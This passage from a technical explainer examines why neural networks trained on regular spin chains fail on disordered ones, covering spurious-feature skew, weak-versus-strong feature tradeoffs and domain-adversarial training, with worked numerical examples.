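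A later experiment on the same images suggests that the networks differed mainly in how they responded to stain colour. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), five ResNet-18 networks trained with different seeds reached an average AUC (the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect) of 0.754 on images from the new hospital, with a standard deviation of 0.059. Converting all images to a common staining colour raised the average to 0.984 and cut the standard deviation to 0.001. By contrast, a random colour transformation of the same mathematical form lowered the average to 0.631. Some of the drop in standard deviation was inevitable, because scores near the maximum of 1 have little room to vary.

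Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared three sources of randomness in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks while varying only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, or only dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Among networks of nearly equal accuracy, varying the starting weights often produced the most disagreement about individual inputs. On tabular data it also generally produced the least agreement about which input features mattered, but the three sources differed less on images. The tests used only inputs similar to the training data.

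Data order alone can determine whether a network generalises. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes pretrained networks that learned to judge whether two shapes are the same. In two configurations, some of the five seeds did well on all three changed test sets and the others did much worse on all three, although only the order of the training examples varied. Jordan confirms an earlier finding that a tiny change in the starting weights can produce as much disagreement as a completely new seed, depending on how long training lasts. It may therefore be hard to tell from the starting weights which spin-chain networks will generalise.

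### Geometric and statistical skew

Underspecification allows some networks to succeed, but it doesn't explain why 95% of them failed. For that, training has to favour the misleading features. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why this would happen even when a reliable feature predicts every label. They analysed linear classifiers with the score

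$$w_{inv}\cdot x_{inv} + w_{sp}\,x_{sp} + b,$$

where $x_{inv}$ is the reliable ("invariant") feature, such as the shape of a cow or camel, and $x_{sp}$ is the misleading ("spurious") one, such as a background of grass or sand. The background matches the animal in a share $p$ of the training examples, the majority, and mismatches it in the rest, the minority.

Geometric skew affects the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Let the labels be $y=\pm1$. Suppose the hardest majority examples have $x_{inv}=0.1y$ and $x_{sp}=y$. The minority is small and happens to contain no cases that hard, so its hardest examples have $x_{inv}=0.5y$ and $x_{sp}=-y$. A classifier using shape alone needs $w_{inv}=10$. One that also uses the background has to satisfy

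$$0.1\,w_{inv}+w_{sp}\ge 1, \qquad 0.5\,w_{inv}-w_{sp}\ge 1,$$

and the smallest solution is $w_{inv}\approx3.33$, $w_{sp}\approx0.67$, a weight vector of length 3.4. The background makes the hard majority examples cheap to classify, so the maximum-margin classifier uses it. When a hard example later appears against the other background, its score on the correct side is $0.33-0.67=-0.33$, and the classifier gets it wrong.

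Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $r$ be the length of the shape-only weights needed for the minority divided by the length needed for all the data. If $x_{sp}=\pm1$, then

$$1-2\sqrt r \;\le\; w_{sp} \;\le\; \frac1r-1 .$$

In the example, $r=0.2$, so $w_{sp}$ must lie between about 0.11 and 4. A small minority gives a small $r$ and a heavy reliance on the background. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the required weights grew with the number of training examples, probably because larger samples contain harder cases.

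Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose that $x_{inv}=y$ in every example and $x_{sp}=\pm y$, so neither group is harder than the other. The maximum-margin classifier now ignores the background. But gradient descent on the exponential loss, with very small steps, changes the background's weight at the rate

$$\frac{dw_{sp}}{dt} = e^{-w_{inv}}\big(p\,e^{-w_{sp}} - (1-p)\,e^{w_{sp}}\big).$$

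If both weights start at zero, $w_{sp}$ initially grows at rate $2p-1$, so the classifier starts to use the background at once. The weight $w_{sp}$ then settles at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.10 when $p=0.9$, while $w_{inv}$ keeps growing, but only like $\ln t$. The ratio $w_{sp}/w_{inv}$ is about 0.17 at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.08 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$, so training a thousand times longer only halves the relative influence of the background. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio decays like $1/\ln t$ for the whole class of tasks they consider.

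To test statistical skew in neural networks, researchers duplicated majority examples until they outnumbered minority examples ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the maximum-margin classifier, but a fully connected network trained on MNIST and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 both became more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

Regular spin chains are close to the extreme case of $p=1$. Away from the transition, nothing in the training data contradicts the non-edge signals, so neither kind of skew has a minority of examples to limit it. Slightly disordered training chains may help by adding some weak contradictions, which would fit the rise from 5 successes to 22. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) gives similar evidence from language models trained on a grammar task, with 50 seeds per data mixture. The models memorised examples when the data had little diversity and settled on general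 rules when it had more. Training was unstable at intermediate levels.

These linear results can't explain why a few networks differ from the rest. The loss of a regularised linear classifier has a single minimum, so training should reach nearly the same solution from every seed. Jordan confirmed this on CIFAR-10, where the accuracy of such a classifier varied by less than 0.01 points between runs. A convolutional network also learns the features its classifier uses, and these can depend on the starting weights. Skew may therefore explain why networks generally rely on misleading signals, and differences in the learned features may explain the exceptions.

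### Many weak features against one strong one

On the spin chain, the misleading signals are spread over many eigenstates, each of which may be only a weak guide to the phase. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, show how such features can beat a strong one. In their model, one feature equals the label $y=\pm1$ with probability $p=0.95$. Each of $d$ other features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has mean $\eta y$ and variance $1/d$, so it has the correct sign with probability

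$$\Phi(\eta\sqrt d),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, this is 99.9%, well above the 95% available from the strong feature. Training for accuracy therefore favours the weak features. But a shift of $2\eta$ in each of them, which is tiny when $d$ is large, reverses their average and makes the classifier wrong almost every time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with accuracy $1-\delta$ on unchanged data has an accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ against the worst such shift. For $p=0.95$ and 99% accuracy on unchanged data, the limit is 19%. The argument depends on the strong feature being imperfect. With the same accuracy on unchanged data, $p=0.999$ gives a limit of 999%, which is no restriction. If $p=1$, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust by using the strong feature alone.

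Edge states are almost perfectly predictive in the regular chains used for training, so the networks did not need weak features to improve their accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues raise the same objection to this type of explanation in general. The remaining reasons to use weak features are that they increase the margin or that training finds them sooner.

### How a shift can push every input into one class

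Suppose a network computes a score by adding twenty weak features, each $+0.5$ for the first class and $-0.5$ for the second, and one strong feature, which is $+3$ for the first class and $-3$ for the second. A positive score means the first class. A second network uses the same features but multiplies the strong one by 4 and the weak ones by 0.1. Both networks give the first class a score of $+13$ and the second a score of $-13$. Suppose a shift then sets every weak feature to $+0.4$ for both classes and leaves the strong feature unchanged. In the first network, the weak features now add 8 to every score, so the scores become 11 and 5 and both classes are labeled as the first. In the second network, the weak features add only 0.8, so the scores become 12.8 and $-11.2$ and both classes are still labeled correctly.

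| Input | Score with all weights 1 | Score with weights 4 (strong) and 0.1 (weak) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, first class | 13 | 13 |
| Clean, second class | −13 | −13 |
| Changed, first class | 11 | 12.8 |
| Changed, second class | 5 | −11.2 |

The two networks give identical scores on clean data, so neither the training loss nor a test on clean data can distinguish them. After the shift, the first network gives every input the same label, while the second still labels every input correctly.

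The first network is also confident when it is wrong. If the score is the difference between the two class scores, a score of 5 means a probability of 99.3%. In the earlier example of a fading signal, no wrong prediction could reach 60%. Confident errors on balanced classes are therefore evidence against a fading signal. Weak features can also cause unconfident errors, however. If the shift had set them to $+0.16$, second-class inputs would have scored only 0.2, giving the wrong class a probability of 55%.

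The shift produces a single label only if it moves the weak features in the same direction. Suppose disorder replaced each weak feature with an independent random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Their sum would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the strong feature would still produce the right label about 91% of the time, and the errors would fall in both classes. Disorder would have to push many of the failing spin-chain network's features towards "topological" at once to explain why the network favours that class.

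With only twenty weak features, the maximum-margin classifier would still classify inputs correctly after this shift. It weights each feature in proportion to its size on clean data, so the strong feature contributes $\pm3\times3=\pm9$ and each shifted weak feature contributes $0.5\times0.4=0.2$. The classifier fails once there are more than 45 weak features, because their total then exceeds 9. Many weak features can therefore outweigh a strong one, even when the strong one predicts every label correctly. A spin-chain input has about 2,500 entries, so 45 weak signals are plausible, although no one has counted how many the failing networks use.

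The example can also produce the pattern that the depth account describes. In the layer that holds all 21 features, a changed second-class input is 4.0 from the clean mean of its own class and 6.0 from that of the first class. In the next layer, which holds only the first network's score, the input has a score of 5, which is 18 from the mean of its own class and 8 from that of the first class. Changed inputs would look correctly placed in the earlier layer and misplaced in the later one. The weights between the two layers would cause this, and the earlier layer would still contain everything needed to separate the classes.

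In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested where in a network reliance on misleading features does harm. For instance, they added class-related digits to CIFAR-10 images so that a network could read the digit instead of recognising the object. They then trained pairs of networks that shared some blocks of layers, and trained the remaining blocks on either clean or altered images.

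One experiment measured how much useful information a set of early blocks had lost by training those blocks on altered images and the later blocks on clean ones, then comparing the error with that of a fully clean network. Extending the set one block at a time showed how much each block contributed. The early blocks contributed mostly to encoding the misleading feature, and the deeper blocks to losing the features that identify the object. No single block accounted for the whole effect. The main results connect the choice of features with a loss of class information in deeper layers, but they come from networks pretrained on ImageNet and may not apply to tiny networks trained from scratch.

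### Domain-adversarial training on the spin chain

If misleading features cause the failures, discouraging a network from using features that change under disorder should help. Huembeli and colleagues did this with domain-adversarial training on labelled regular chains and unlabelled disordered ones. A convolutional feature extractor feeds a label predictor, which learns to identify the phase using the regular chains, and a domain classifier, which learns to tell regular chains from disordered ones.

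The domain classifier tries to reduce its own loss $L_d$, while the extractor tries to increase it and at the same time reduce the label predictor's loss $L_y$. At each step, the extractor's weights $\theta_f$ change by

$$\Delta\theta_f = -\mu\,\nabla_{\theta_f}\big(L_y - L_d\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the step size and $\nabla_{\theta_f}$ is the gradient with respect to those weights. The minus sign in front of $L_d$ comes from a "gradient reversal" layer, which flips the domain classifier's gradient before it reaches the extractor. In the twenty-feature example, the weak features give the domain away, because they equal $\pm0.5$ in clean data and $+0.4$ in changed data. The strong feature has the same values in both. The extractor can therefore confuse the domain classifier by dropping the weak features and keeping the strong one.

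Huembeli and colleagues used open chains of 64 sites, with a disorder of 2 within cells and 1 between them. The domain-adversarial network's predictions, averaged over 1,000 disorder realisations, closely matched the winding number. An ordinary convolutional network of the same design, trained only on regular chains, failed to reproduce the phase transition. The domain-adversarial method also transferred from regular SSH chains to the Kitaev chain, a different model that also has edge states, although the predicted transition was slightly off. For magnetic spins in a random field, an ordinary network did just as well, because the sum of all the spins identifies the phase with or without the field, and a convolutional network learns this sum easily.

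These results fit the explanation based on misleading features, but they also fit others. The domain-adversarial network saw disordered chains during training, and matching the two distributions could also correct a weakened signal or move misplaced representations back to the clean clusters. Huembeli and colleagues also don't report a success rate over different starting weights, and an ordinary network that succeeds 5% of the time will usually fail in a single comparison. Training 100 domain-adversarial networks and checking whether they use the edge states would be a stronger test.

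The method is also limited because aligning two domains does not guarantee that their classes align. The domain classifier is not given the phase of a disordered chain. If the extractor placed disordered topological chains on the regular trivial cluster and disordered trivial chains on the regular topological one, the two distributions could match perfectly while every disordered chain got the wrong label.

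Different class proportions also cause errors. If half the regular chains but 70% of the disordered ones are topological, a perfect match puts half the disordered chains in each cluster, so at least 20% of them end up in the wrong one. The effect would be small for the spin chain at this level of disorder. About 57% of long chains are topological when $v/w$ ranges evenly from 0 to 2, so matching them to an even split would misplace at least 7%.

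Huembeli and colleagues saw a similar failure when they joined the ends of the chain to form a ring. A ring has no edge states, so the network has to identify the phase from the bulk of the chain, and its label predictor no longer located the transition correctly. But at a weak disorder of 0.2, the two phases formed separate clusters in a t-SNE plot of the extracted features, and a clustering algorithm applied to that plot located the transition to within about 1% without labels. The features still distinguished the phases of disordered chains, but the label predictor had learned its boundary only from regular chains, and that boundary did not fit the disordered ones.
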